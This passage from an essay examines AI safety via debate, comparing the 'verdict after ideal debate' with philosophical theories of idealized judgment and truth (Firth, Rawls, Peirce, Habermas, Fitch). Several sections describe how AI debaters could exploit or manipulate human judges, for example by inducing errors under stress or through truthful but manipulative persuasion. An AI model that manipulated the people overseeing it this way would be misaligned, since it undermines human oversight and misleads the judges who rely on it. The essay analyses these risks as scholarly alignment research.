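Dai's case shows how much depends on the distribution μ. Irving had already named two candidates in the post. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily face. The other is the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the human judge, which researchers can observe in the debaters' behavior.

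As in the prime count, rare mistakes can decide many debates, because debaters choose what to ask. Suppose people misjudge one question in 10,000, and all of the misjudged questions are about whether some new safety scheme will work. In debates about safety research, half of the questions that reach a person might be of that kind, so the error rate on those that reach a person could be as high as 50 percent, compared with 0.01 percent across all questions.

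Measuring ε on the questions that actually come up avoids this gap and makes it harder for Bob to wipe out a whole subject. But we can know which questions debaters ask without knowing how often people answer them wrongly. That error rate may not even be fixed. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or stressed, and that manipulation in particular produces errors in a predictable direction. A debater could then cause the errors it needs rather than rely on ones people already make.

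## A moral question put to debate and to other idealized judges

Irving's ε makes sense only if the question has a correct answer that people can get wrong. The question about supersonic airliners clearly has one. It is less clear that there is one when the question is whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to the younger of two patients. Suppose she is 30 and he is 70. Each will die without the ventilator, and they are equally likely to survive with it. A survivor could expect to live about 50 more years in her case and about 15 in his. Someone who knew all this could still be torn between saving her and drawing lots.

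Philosophers defined correct moral answers by idealized judgment long before anyone proposed debate. Under such a definition, the hospital should save the younger patient if some person or group would endorse that under improved conditions. The definitions differ over whose judgment to improve and how, and many objections to them also apply to defining the correct answer as the verdict after ideal debate.

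### Improving the judge

According to Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952), a moral judgment about x means "Any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" (quoted in Ben-Moshe, *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*). This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal stake and holds consistent views. Firth accepted that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

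Such an observer would know both patients' prospects exactly and picture each family's grief equally vividly. The hospital should choose the younger patient if every ideal observer would approve of doing so. But Firth doesn't specify how much weight the observer gives the younger patient's 35 additional years against the older patient's equal claim to be saved. If he defined the observer as someone who weighs such things correctly, the theory would be circular.

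Nobody can consult this observer, either. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we only have to predict its reactions, as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation ourselves. Marilyn Friedman, a critic of the theory, recommends talking to other people instead, because they notice biases that we can't see in ourselves. Kawall welcomes this as a good way to find out what the observer would think. If debate is another way, the observer's approval would be the standard of correctness and the judge's verdict would be evidence of that approval, which is a moral version of the evidence reading.

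Full-information accounts are about what is good for a person, not about what is right. They say that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew all the relevant facts and what each option would be like to live through. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but eating it would still benefit them if they would love the taste. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces these accounts to Henry Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill and counts John Rawls among their later supporters.

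The older patient may be demanding the ventilator without knowing what weeks of sedation and months of recovery are like. If he would refuse it with that knowledge, the hospital no longer has to choose between the patients. If both would still want it, it would be good for both, but the hospital has only one. In that case, full information corrects each patient's view of their own interests but doesn't settle who should get the ventilator.

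In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described his method for moral questions, reflective equilibrium. You start with the judgments you are most confident about and look for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one, and you continue until they fit together. Someone might start from the principle that hospitals should save as many years of life as possible. Poor people die younger on average, so this principle favors a rich patient over a poor one of the same age. The person can accept that result, drop the principle or amend it. The method makes a person's views more coherent, but it doesn't determine which view to revise.

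In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell use the same term for a more ambitious idea, which adds full information to Rawls's reflection. They imagine pointing out a person's biases and giving that person all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Alignment could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". But Irving and Askell doubt that the concept is well defined for actual people, and they cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning against imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, hidden by a faulty psychological shell. If there is no such agent, removing someone's errors may not reveal a settled view about ventilators.

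Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people we wish we were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky required more agreement for positive action than for a veto. The extrapolation improves people's character as well as their knowledge. For example, someone who felt contempt for old people but wished they didn't would lose the contempt. If the extrapolated wishes still conflicted over the two patients, the AI would have no instruction about the ventilator.

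### Improving what the judge hears

The judge in a debate is an ordinary person, with no improvements, who decides after hearing Alice argue for the younger patient and Bob argue for drawing lots. Alice and Bob compete to supply S in the question "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" Irving and Askell suggest that people may answer this question more accurately than one that asks only which they prefer.

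Alice might first say that the hospital should save whoever has more years ahead. Bob could reply that this would mean always passing over a 32-year-old for a 30-year-old, which seems petty. Alice could then limit her principle to large differences in age, and Bob could ask why a large difference matters if a small one doesn't. The judge would go through something like Rawls's method, except that an opponent would have an incentive to find the clashes between principles and judgments about cases.

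In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), Irving described the aim as simulating what someone would have thought after considering the matter for much longer. Suppose an AI names the best paper on some topic in psychology. To check its answer, a person would have to look at all the other papers. It is quicker to ask a competing AI to find a better one. If the competitor can't, that is some evidence that the first AI was right. Bob can likewise search for a case that Alice's principle handles badly. But whether a better paper exists doesn't depend on the judge, whereas if the judge's verdict defines the correct answer, a case counts against Alice's principle only if it would sway the judge.

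Irving doesn't want to simulate unlimited reflection, though. He told Clearer Thinking that it is better to "go a little ways and then stop", because a long chain of reasoning towards a strange conclusion is hard to check. He also said reflection shouldn't strip out emotion, and that a person might think for a while and return to their first intuition. This caution fits a short limit on statements better than the open-ended stopping rule in the 2018 paper.

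| Standard | Who judges | What improves | Who selects the arguments | If people disagree | Could an AI be trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | An imagined, impartial observer | Knowledge, imagination, impartiality | Nobody, since the observer knows everything | No answer unless all ideal observers react alike | Only on guesses about the observer |
| Full information | The person whose good is at stake | Knowledge of what each option is like | Nobody, since the person knows everything relevant | Each person has their own good | Only on partly informed preferences |
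| Reflective equilibrium | A person who reflects | The fit between judgments and principles | The person | People may reach different equilibria | Only on an approximation |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Extrapolated humanity | Knowledge, speed of thought, character, shared history | The extrapolation | The AI acts only where wishes agree | No known way to compute it |
| HCH | A person with many copies | Time and help | The person and the copies | Each person has their own HCH | Yes, approximately, by amplification |
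| Verdict after ideal debate | An ordinary person | What the judge hears | Two rival debaters | Each judge has their own verdict | Yes, approximately, by self-play |

The big advantage of debate is that researchers can ask an ordinary person to read a transcript and judge it, whereas nobody can interview an ideal observer. The drawback is that the judge starts with all their usual prejudices. A judge who thinks old people matter less will still think so at the end unless Bob finds a statement that changes their mind. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the judge would only need to wish to be rid of the prejudice.

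### Does the order of the arguments matter?

Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that even a person who eventually learned everything might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned it. Ordinary life often works this way. You meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to another state with them, read Seneca and make new friends, and some years later you care about different things. If you had read the same books before meeting the same people, you might have drawn other conclusions from what you read.

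Reflective equilibrium has this problem too. Someone who starts with the principle that every life counts equally might come to see the wish to save the younger patient as a prejudice, while another person who starts with that wish might justify it with a theory of fairness in which everyone deserves a chance to reach old age. Both could reach coherent views, and Rawls's method doesn't determine where to start.

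Debate can also face this problem, even though the formula in the first section returns a definite verdict for any fixed set of rules, because changing the speaking order can reverse the verdict. Suppose a judge sides with whoever made the last emotional appeal. The judge rules for drawing lots if Bob speaks last and describes the older patient's wife of 45 years, but rules for Alice if she speaks last and describes the younger patient's two small children.

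Kovařík and Carey check for errors by swapping the speaking order. A different verdict after the swap reveals an error only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the verdict. If the verdict defines the correct answer about the ventilator, the difference shows only that each speaking order gives its own definition.

We could count an answer as correct only if it wins in both orders. For this judge, neither answer would then be correct, just as some claims and their denials both failed under Irving's rule for overruling human judgments. That seems better than letting a coin toss over who speaks first decide which patient lives. Still, order effects are probably worse in debate than in private reflection, where a person comes across arguments in a more or less accidental order. Debaters arrange their arguments to win, so if the timing of an appeal can sway the judge, they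 will find that out.

### Which improved self?

Another objection is that the same person may have many ideal versions, and they may disagree. Sobel recalls that he, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb, in papers from 1988 to 1995, doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life open to them. His own example was that someone who had already experienced many possible first kisses could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone.

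The older patient faces a similar difficulty. To be fully informed, he would need to know what it is like to recover and live to 85, and also what it is like to die now, content that 70 years were enough. Someone who had lived through dozens of such endings would no longer approach any of them as he does. We could inform him without having him live through them, but different ways of doing so might leave him wanting different things.

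Carlsmith extends this point with the example of "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Joe can't understand. The present Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies. Perhaps galaxy Joe has discovered something precious, or improvement has made his values alien. Several equally well-informed galaxy Joes could also want different things.

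Carlsmith argues that people have no definite set of values stored in their heads, only a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into a definite set of values, so we can't hold those values fixed while improving everything else, or use them to check whether the idealization went well. If people did have such a set stored in their heads, we could read it directly and wouldn't need to idealize anyone.

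Letting people choose their own idealization doesn't solve this. Someone's present wishes about how to improve may conflict, and treating them as final would put them beyond criticism. Asking the improved self is circular, since we have to know which improved self to ask. The improved self's approval is also too easy a test to pass, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing.

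Debate does not need a judge like galaxy Joe. The person who endorses drawing lots after a debate is much the same person who sat down to listen, and can usually say which argument was convincing. Unlike galaxy Joe, the judge can therefore speak for the person who began the debate. But there are still different idealizations to choose from, because a debate can be set up in different ways. The same judge might endorse drawing lots after four statements and saving the younger patient after forty. And though the judge is still an ordinary person, the debaters may know far more about persuasion than anyone the judge has met.

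Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists and leaves them convinced that they now see the truth. Suppose Alice finds an equally truthful statement that makes judges stop caring about people over 65. Bob could point to a false step in a debate about a prime count, but here he can only object that Alice is manipulating the judge, who no longer sees it as manipulation.

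Carlsmith considers testing whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message at all. Researchers could try this in debate by assigning Alice the other side. If the same tearful story also wins when she argues for drawing lots, the judge is probably responding to the storytelling. But the test would miss a manipulative argument that works for only one conclusion. Some attachments that most people think are fine would also fail the test, such as love for one's hometown, since people would have loved another town if they had grown up there.

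Carlsmith concludes that imagined ideal selves can advise us but can't settle what we should value, and that we have to take some responsibility for choosing. On that view, the verdict after ideal debate would be advice to the hospital, which could reasonably ask how the debaters had won before following it.

### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic problem, which Sobel explains using Enoch's comparison with a watch. Replacing a weak battery makes sense because there is a correct time, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a slow watch would be as right as any other, and this reason for replacing the battery would disappear. Enoch argues that improving a moral judge likewise makes sense if there is an independent truth for the judge to track. Without one, the choice of ideal conditions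 looks like a way to get the answers we already wanted.

The usual case for debate is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But if the judge's verdict defines the correct answer, there is no independent standard by which the verdict after ideal debate is more accurate than the judge's first impression or the verdict after two statements. Anyone who prefers the verdict after ideal debate because such debate exposes more lies is relying on truths that don't depend on the verdict. Supporters of the definition reading therefore need some other reason to care about ideal debate.

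Sobel offers the best reply, which is that the independent truths can be non-moral facts about the options. Suppose Bob falsely tells the judge that the younger patient has an incurable cancer, and the judge turns against giving her the ventilator. The judge has rejected an option that doesn't exist. When Alice exposes the lie, the judge can respond to the real option, and nobody has to assume an independent moral truth about it. Sobel compares this to a careful test of ice cream flavors. The testers clean the taster's palate between samples so that the taster experiences each flavor accurately, but they don't need to know in advance which flavor the taster should prefer.

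This explains why exposing factual lies is worthwhile even if the judge's response partly makes the answer correct, but it doesn't justify everything that happens in a debate. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't give an accurate picture of the options. Debaters choose statements that win, so the judge may get a heartbreaking portrait of one patient and a dry statistic about the other, and end up with a lopsided picture even though everything said was true. Sobel's article also defends only accounts of a person's own good, although he thinks the reply extends to accounts of reasons for action. A judge who chooses between two strangers is a harder case. And even once Alice and Bob agree on every medical fact, the judge still has to weigh 35 years of life against an equal chance for both patients, and more accuracy about the facts won't help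 with that.

Ben-Moshe's reply to Enoch starts from how people already treat one another's judgments. The theory draws on Adam Smith, who thought we learn to judge ourselves by imagining an impartial spectator. A child enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until he realizes his brother drew it. Later he may also discount her praise for his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for someone without a personal stake. So we give less weight to approval from people who are misinformed or biased. Smith thought moral judgment begins as approval and disapproval, and Ben-Moshe concludes that approval under better conditions can *constitute* what is right.

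Enoch responds to arguments of this kind by saying that our practices assume a truth that bias keeps people from seeing. Ben-Moshe doesn't try to refute this conclusively and writes mainly for readers who already doubt that there are independent moral facts. The reply is only partly helpful for debate. It supports having an informed judge with no stake in the outcome. Debaters can inform the judge, but the hospital has to make sure the judge isn't the younger patient's mother.

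According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage a revisionary account, which admits that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offers a better one to replace it. An AI company could offer the verdict after ideal debate as such a replacement. Irving and Askell mention that philosophers dispute whether any actions are objectively good, and that objective goodness isn't available as a target for training anyway. The verdict is available, at least approximately. Ease of training gives the company a reason to adopt the definition, but the two patients may not find that reason very persuasive. The company would have to show that people can live with decisions made this way.

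### A truthful answer to the wrong request

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on the debate experiments with human judges described earlier, rejects the argument that alignment would be easy if all these problems were solved and debate reliably produced truthful answers. According to that argument, we could just ask the AI for the right thing to do. The defensible claim is that debate leads to whatever a sufficiently thoughtful and dedicated person would conclude. Michael thinks people stretch this claim to cover questions about what somebody wants, for which we don't have a suitable training signal.

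Suppose the hospital's director asks an AI to write a policy that saves as many years of life as possible. An overseer uses a debate to check the policy and rewards the AI for following the instruction. The policy puts many disabled patients last because their life expectancy is lower. The director never wanted that, but the overseer knows only what she said. Michael calls the difference between what people say and what they want the specification gap. Alice and Bob could argue with perfect honesty about whether the policy maximizes years of life without ever discussing whether it is what the director wants.

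The director could judge the debates herself. Michael sees several difficulties with this:

- The debaters have to understand her values to know which arguments are relevant.
- Other directors have other values, so no single debater would suit all of them.
- Training on a large scale requires an AI model of the judge. It may be possible to model shared standards of truthfulness, but a model of many different people's values could fail on the people who use the system later.

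The biggest difficulty is that the director may be wrong about what she wants, or somebody may have manipulated her into wanting it. She might sincerely favor saving the most years of life until she has to explain the policy to an old man's family. Michael calls this the idealization gap. Ideally, an improved version of the director would oversee the AI, but no such person exists to provide the training signal. Carlsmith raises the same problem for philosophers.

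Michael proposes an experiment called Specification Sandwiching. In ordinary sandwiching, a non-expert supervises an AI with the help of a method such as debate, and researchers check whether the results are as good as an expert's. The new version goes roughly like this:

1. A person with unreflective preferences writes down what they want an AI to do.
2. Another AI helps them think about what they really want and how to express it.
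3. They revise the instructions.
4. Researchers use debate or a similar method to train an AI to follow the revised instructions.

The experiment succeeds if the person looks back and thinks the first version was mistaken. An audience member asked how anyone would know the new version was better. Michael admitted a manipulated person might say the same thing, but he hopes researchers can identify the conditions under which people make this mistake and design the process to avoid them.

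That would require assumptions about how manipulation differs from helpful advice, and Michael expects to need them. A control group could make the results easier to interpret. Its members would talk to an AI that tried to persuade them to adopt an arbitrary policy, such as giving the ventilator to whichever patient lives closer. Satisfaction would be very weak evidence if they were just as pleased with their revised instructions as everyone else. It would be some evidence if they were less pleased, though a more skillful manipulator might still leave people more satisfied.

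### Judges who still disagree

Imagine that a nurse and a retired teacher each judge an ideal debate about the ventilator. The nurse rules for the younger patient, and the teacher rules for drawing lots. Neither has misunderstood a medical fact, and no further statement would change either judge's mind.

If each judge's verdict defined the correct answer, both judges would be right, which is odd when they are arguing about who should get a single machine. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this result. On that theory, both judges make claims about how any ideal observer would react, so they can't both be right.

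They could both be wrong, however, if ideal observers don't agree. Ben-Moshe quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who suggested that ideal observers might agree on some moral questions and not on others. Perhaps all of them would condemn selling the ventilator to the highest bidder but disagree about how much age matters. Ben-Moshe's own version of the theory leaves many matters to local custom, within limits that an impartial spectator would set for every society and that rule out slavery. Two hospitals might follow different rules about age without either being wrong, as long as both took every patient's interests into account.

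Irving and Askell expect some disagreement between people and between cultures to remain even at reflective equilibrium, but they don't think an aligned AI has to resolve it. The AI should recognize that the question depends on a disagreement, then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or return the question to people for further deliberation. They admit that the AI can't always do this. For example, a car whose brakes fail in front of an obstacle has to swerve left or right. But for long-term safety, they think inaction is usually a safe fallback, because it leaves us where we would have been without a powerful AI.

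The ventilator case looks more like the failing brakes, because both patients die if the hospital waits for the judges to agree. Drawing lots isn't a neutral compromise, since it is what the teacher wanted and the nurse thinks it risks throwing away 35 years of life. An AI adviser can still decline to choose, and the doctors will then follow whatever rule the hospital already has. That is safe in that the AI does no harm that wouldn't have happened anyway, but whether it is good for the patients depends on the rule.

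Deliberation is more useful before the emergency. Irving told Clearer Thinking that he tries to avoid combining people's preferences. Where he can't, he favors putting a lot of effort into a small amount of human input and letting it guide the rest of the system. Researchers at DeepMind, for instance, have held sessions modeled on citizens' juries to ask people from particular backgrounds how AI systems should behave. A hospital could ask a similar jury to spend several weekends on a rule for allocating scarce ventilators. Alice and Bob would then debate whether the rule favors the younger patient, and a judge who disliked the rule could still apply it.

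This makes the debate easier to judge by changing its question. The nurse and the teacher might agree that the rule calls for drawing lots and still disagree about whether the hospital *should* draw lots. The jury also has to decide what to do if its members can't agree.

The fallback also requires the AI to notice that people disagree, which it can't do from a single judge's verdict. The formula returns yes for the nurse and no for the teacher, and neither answer shows whether anyone would object. Researchers would have to put the same question to several judges, or to models of them, and decide how many dissenters are enough for the AI to hold back. If one is enough, the AI will rarely be able to give moral advice, but if it takes half, the AI will often side with a majority against people whom no argument could have persuaded.

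## A coin nobody sees: truths that no argument can settle

Perhaps no argument could move the nurse or the teacher because neither has any fact left to learn. But a coin toss can involve a plain fact that no argument can reveal. Suppose Alice and Bob watch a coin land, and somebody melts it before the judge arrives. Alice says it landed heads, and Bob says tails.

Irving and colleagues mention such a case to explain why debaters need evidence that they can't fake. They say a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their one-pixel image game, the power to reveal evidence works even when nobody uses it. If Alice lies about the color of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he admits that she is right. With the melted coin, neither side has anything to reveal. Asking for details doesn't help, because Alice can describe how the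 coin rolled and where it stopped, and Bob can give the same description with the other face up.

### What the definition returns

The verdict therefore depends on how the judge treats claims that have no evidence for or against them.

| The judge's policy | "It landed heads" | "It landed tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse a claim only if the debate supports it | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Endorse a claim unless the debate refutes it | Correct | Correct |
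| Endorse whatever was likelier beforehand, for a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time | Correct | Incorrect |
| Toss another coin to break the tie | Depends on the second coin | Depends on the second coin |

Under the third policy, about 490 of every 1,000 tosses land tails, and the definition counts all of them as heads. A judge who reports a probability does no better, since 0.51 is off by about 0.5 whichever way the coin landed, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The judge could reward a debater for admitting that the judge has no way to tell, but that wouldn't make either answer correct.

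On the evidence reading, none of this is surprising, because a debate without evidence produces a worthless verdict. On the definition reading, the first two policies break a basic rule about truth. The philosopher Crispin Wright derives the rule in four steps. Wright (1998), in *Truth*, starts from the principle that a statement P is true exactly when P:

1. It is true that P if and only if P.
2. It is true that not-P if and only if not-P. (This is line 1 with not-P in place of P.)
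3. It is not true that P if and only if not-P. (This is line 1 with both sides negated.)
4. P fails to be true exactly when not-P is true. (This follows from 2 and 3.)

So if it isn't true that the coin landed heads, it is true that it didn't. Line 4 fails if we replace "true" with "justified", because sometimes we have no justification for either P or not-P. It fails for "endorsed by the judge" for the same reason. The third policy satisfies line 4, but only by getting nearly half the tosses wrong.

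### Peirce and Putnam

Wright's argument concerns justification by the evidence someone happens to have. Several philosophers have instead defined truth by what people would accept under ideal conditions, which allow more than a debate does.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, gave the best-known definition of this kind. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (Peirce, 1878) defines truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". For example, different scientists might measure the speed of light using the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, the apparent shift of the stars, or laboratory equipment. Their results differ at first but converge as their methods improve. Peirce accepted that people might all believe something false for as long as humanity lasts. He thought that if another species capable of inquiry came after us, it would still have to reach the true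 opinion eventually.

Like the verdict after ideal debate, Peirce's final opinion must survive every challenge. But his inquiry has no time limit and includes everyone who investigates, while a debate ends when neither side expects to change one particular judge's mind. Investigators can also build new telescopes and run new experiments, but debaters can only describe or show what is already available. If one judge never stops believing that supersonic airliners didn't exist, that belief can decide a debate, but it doesn't affect Peirce's final opinion.

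People might stop investigating, but Atkins (2018) notes in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* that Peirce later spoke of what people *would* believe if they could find the right method of inquiry. Modern writers usually attribute this conditional version to him. It is also the closest to the debate definition, since nobody expects an ideal debate to take place.

Hilary Putnam, who defended a similar view in the late 1970s and the 1980s, called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, traces how this view changed. Putnam compared ideal conditions to a frictionless surface, which nobody can produce. He later explained that he had never meant a single situation ideal for answering every question. For example, someone who wants to know whether there is a chair in his study is in a very good situation if they are looking around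 the study with the light on, good eyesight and a clear head.

Ideal debate also varies with the question, because different questions call for different arguments. But Putnam puts the person deciding in a good position to find out the answer, which for the coin means standing over it before anyone melts it. In the debate, Alice and Bob stood over the coin but the judge didn't, so even perfect arguments leave the judge in a bad position to find out.

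### Habermas and the cooperative conversation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based his account of truth on discussion between people. In *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, Ueda (2020) states the consensus theory of truth, which holds that a descriptive statement is true if and only if its claim to truth is justified in a discourse, meaning a discussion in which people question the claim and ask for reasons.

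Habermas originally described the right conditions for such a discussion as an "ideal speech situation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the four he later considered most important:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out.
- Everyone has an equal voice.
- Everyone is free to give an honest opinion, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nothing in the process coerces anyone.

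A debate can give both sides an equal voice and avoid coercion, but it has only two speakers, and neither has to be honest. Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people seek an agreement that each freely finds reasonable, from strategic action, in which each pursues their own success. Training by debate makes Alice and Bob strategic by design, since the judge's agreement matters to them only because it earns a reward.

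Habermas thought that good discussion, like debate, includes "a ritualized competition for the better arguments", because an argument is only as strong as the objections it has faced. The people in his discussions compete to find out what is true, whereas the hope behind debate is that speakers who only want to win will expose the same errors.

Habermas later retreated in two ways. He came to think that the phrase "ideal speech situation" suggested a real state of affairs that discussions should try to reach, and he began treating the four conditions as assumptions participants must make when they take a discussion seriously, although they can never confirm that the conditions hold. By 1999 he also held that truth "transcends justification", since even the best justification can turn out to be wrong. This moved him from the definition reading to the evidence reading.

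### Superassertibility

Wright's own candidate looks the most like a debate. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, summarizes it roughly as follows: a statement is superassertible if some available state of information warrants it, and every achievable enlargement of that state still warrants it. If I is a state of information and I′ ⊇ I means that I′ contains everything in I and possibly more, then P is superassertible when

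∃I ∀I′ ⊇ I: I′ warrants P

Compare this with the formula for a debate of two statements:

∃s₀ ∀s₁: H(q, a, s₀, s₁) = 1

Both formulas require a case that survives whatever is added to it. But I′ covers everything people could find out, while s₁ covers everything Bob could say, including invented quotations. A superassertible answer can therefore lose a debate to a clever lie. An answer can also win a debate and later turn out not to be superassertible if somebody discovers a document that neither debater knew about.

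Edwards objects that many of our tests aren't completely reliable, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a camera recorded each toss before the coin was melted, but one photograph in a thousand shows the wrong face because of a fault that leaves no trace. If the photograph shows heads and no other evidence survives, "the coin landed heads" is superassertible, but it is false in about one such case in a thousand.

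### Facts whose evidence is gone

If nobody photographed the coin, more time and better arguments won't reveal how it landed. Peirce considered this objection, citing lost ancient books and forgotten historical details. He answered that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that inquiry, carried far enough, would never settle a clear question. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

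That is a good reason not to declare a question hopeless too early, but it doesn't show that every event leaves a trace. Starlight always carried information about the stars, and scientists learned to read it, but the melted coin may have left no information to read.

Putnam eventually gave up his definition, and *Putnam’s Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018) places the change around 1990. In lectures published in 1994, he used the example of Lizzie Borden, an American woman acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother with an axe. We may never be able to establish whether she did it. Putnam said that if the accusation is true, it is true simply because she killed them, and that there is nothing mysterious about a killing nobody can prove.

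Wright thinks Putnam didn't need to retreat so far. A witness in the house, or Lizzie Borden herself, would have been in a good position to judge the accusation. The theory requires only that we can describe such a position, even if nobody alive today can occupy it. On this view, the coin landed heads if a person with good eyesight who looked at it would have believed that it did.

A defender of the definition reading could use this reply and count "heads" as correct if the judge would have endorsed it in a debate where Alice could show the coin. That gives the right answer, but only because the judge would have seen the coin. If we let an ideal debate include whatever the judge needs to be right, the definition can never fail, but it becomes uninformative. Wright warns that even someone who thinks truth has nothing to do with evidence could accept a definition in terms of "whatever it takes".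 We have to describe the conditions of an ideal debate without simply requiring that they lead to the truth.

This is easy for the coin but much harder for another of Putnam's examples, "There are no intelligent extraterrestrials," because nobody can search the whole universe. Wright suggests that the right conditions would include a thorough theory of how intelligent life arises and enough knowledge of the universe to estimate how likely it is elsewhere. But the best theory might imply that extraterrestrials are extremely unlikely, and they might exist anyway. Wright accepts that anyone who allows for this possibility has given up even the weaker theory he offers on Putnam's behalf.

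### Fitch's argument

Somebody could have looked at the coin before it melted, but in 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument about truths that nobody could know, however lucky they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had given him the proof in 1945, and scholars identified the referee sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

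The argument here is against the claim that every truth can be known. Let Kp mean that someone knows at some time that p, ◇ mean "it is possible that", and □ mean "it is necessary that". The claim is then p → ◇Kp for every p. Suppose that the coin landed heads (p) and that nobody ever knows it.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ ¬Kp | The coin landed heads, and nobody ever knows it |
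| 2 | (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | If every truth can be known, this one can |
| 3 | ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | From 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Suppose someone does know it |
| 5 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | Whoever knows both parts together knows each part |
| 6 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Nobody can know a falsehood, so the second part of 5 gives ¬Kp |
| 7 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Line 6 is a contradiction, so line 4 is false |
| 8 | □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Lines 4 to 7 used only logic, so 7 is necessary |
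| 9 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | From 8, and this contradicts 3 |
| 10 | ¬∃p(p ∧ ¬Kp) | So if every truth can be known, there are no unknown truths |
| 11 | ∀p(p → Kp) | Every truth is known by someone at some time |

Line 11 is absurd. Countless tosses have landed one way or the other without anyone ever knowing which.

The argument carries over to debate if K means that some judge endorses a claim after an ideal debate. If the judge's verdict defines the correct answer, a judge can't endorse a falsehood after an ideal debate, which justifies the step from 5 to 6. If every truth could win such a debate, and a judge who endorses a two-part claim also endorses each part, then every truth does win one at some time. That would mean there are no truths at all if nobody ever holds an ideal debate. The definition would contradict itself if a judge endorsed a whole claim and rejected a part of it, though a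 defender might deny that judges always endorse the parts.

One reply is to change the logic. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow the step from "it is not the case that not-p" to p, so line 11 no longer follows from line 10. But it still follows that if nobody ever knows that p, then not-p. For the melted coin, this is nearly as bad. Nobody ever knows that it landed heads, so it didn't. Nobody ever knows that it didn't land heads either, so it is not the case that it didn't. Intuitionists avoid this contradiction by saying that not every question gets settled while denying that there is any particular question that never gets settled. The position is consistent in their logic, but it is hard to accept about an ordinary coin.

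Dorothy Edgington replies that someone in a different possible situation could have the knowledge. A person who looked at the coin there might know that in *our* situation it landed heads and nobody looked. Timothy Williamson objects that such a person could not pick out our situation from all the others, since nothing that happens here could affect them.

Neil Tennant would limit the claim to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes line 1. Michael Dummett would apply it only to basic statements and build up the truth of complex ones from those. Critics complain that these limits exist mainly to avoid the paradox. Williamson also tries to rebuild the paradox within Tennant's limit. In a version of his example that uses the coin, n is the number of coins in the judge's pocket, and the statement is "The coin landed heads, and if anyone ever knows that, n is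 even." If the coin landed heads and nobody ever knows, the statement is true, because the "if" condition is never met. But anyone who knew the statement would know that the coin landed heads, so n would have to be even. If it is possible to know the statement, it is possible that n is even, and since n stands for one fixed number, n *is* even. The same argument with "odd" proves that n is also odd. Tennant answers that if n is 13, knowing the first statement would require 13 to be even, so his limit already excludes it.

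Even if these limits solve Fitch's problem, they don't help a judge who can't see the coin. "The coin landed heads" is a basic statement that people could know without contradiction, so Tennant's rule and Dummett's both still apply to it. Somebody could have known it by looking, but that doesn't mean a debate could have established it.

### The conditional fallacy

Let N be the sentence "no ideal debate on this question is ever held". N is almost certainly true, since real debaters don't play optimally and few people would want to debate it. Under the definition, N is correct if and only if the judge would endorse it after an ideal debate about N.

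In that debate, Bob would point out that an ideal debate on the question is taking place. Alice would have no good reply, and the judge would rule against N. The definition therefore counts N as incorrect, which means that somebody at some time does hold an ideal debate about it. We seem to have proved that such a debate takes place just by defining a word.

The judge might be unable to tell an ideal debate from an ordinary one, and so endorse N after all. But N is false whenever an ideal debate about it takes place, so the judge would be endorsing a falsehood, and the definition fails in this case too.

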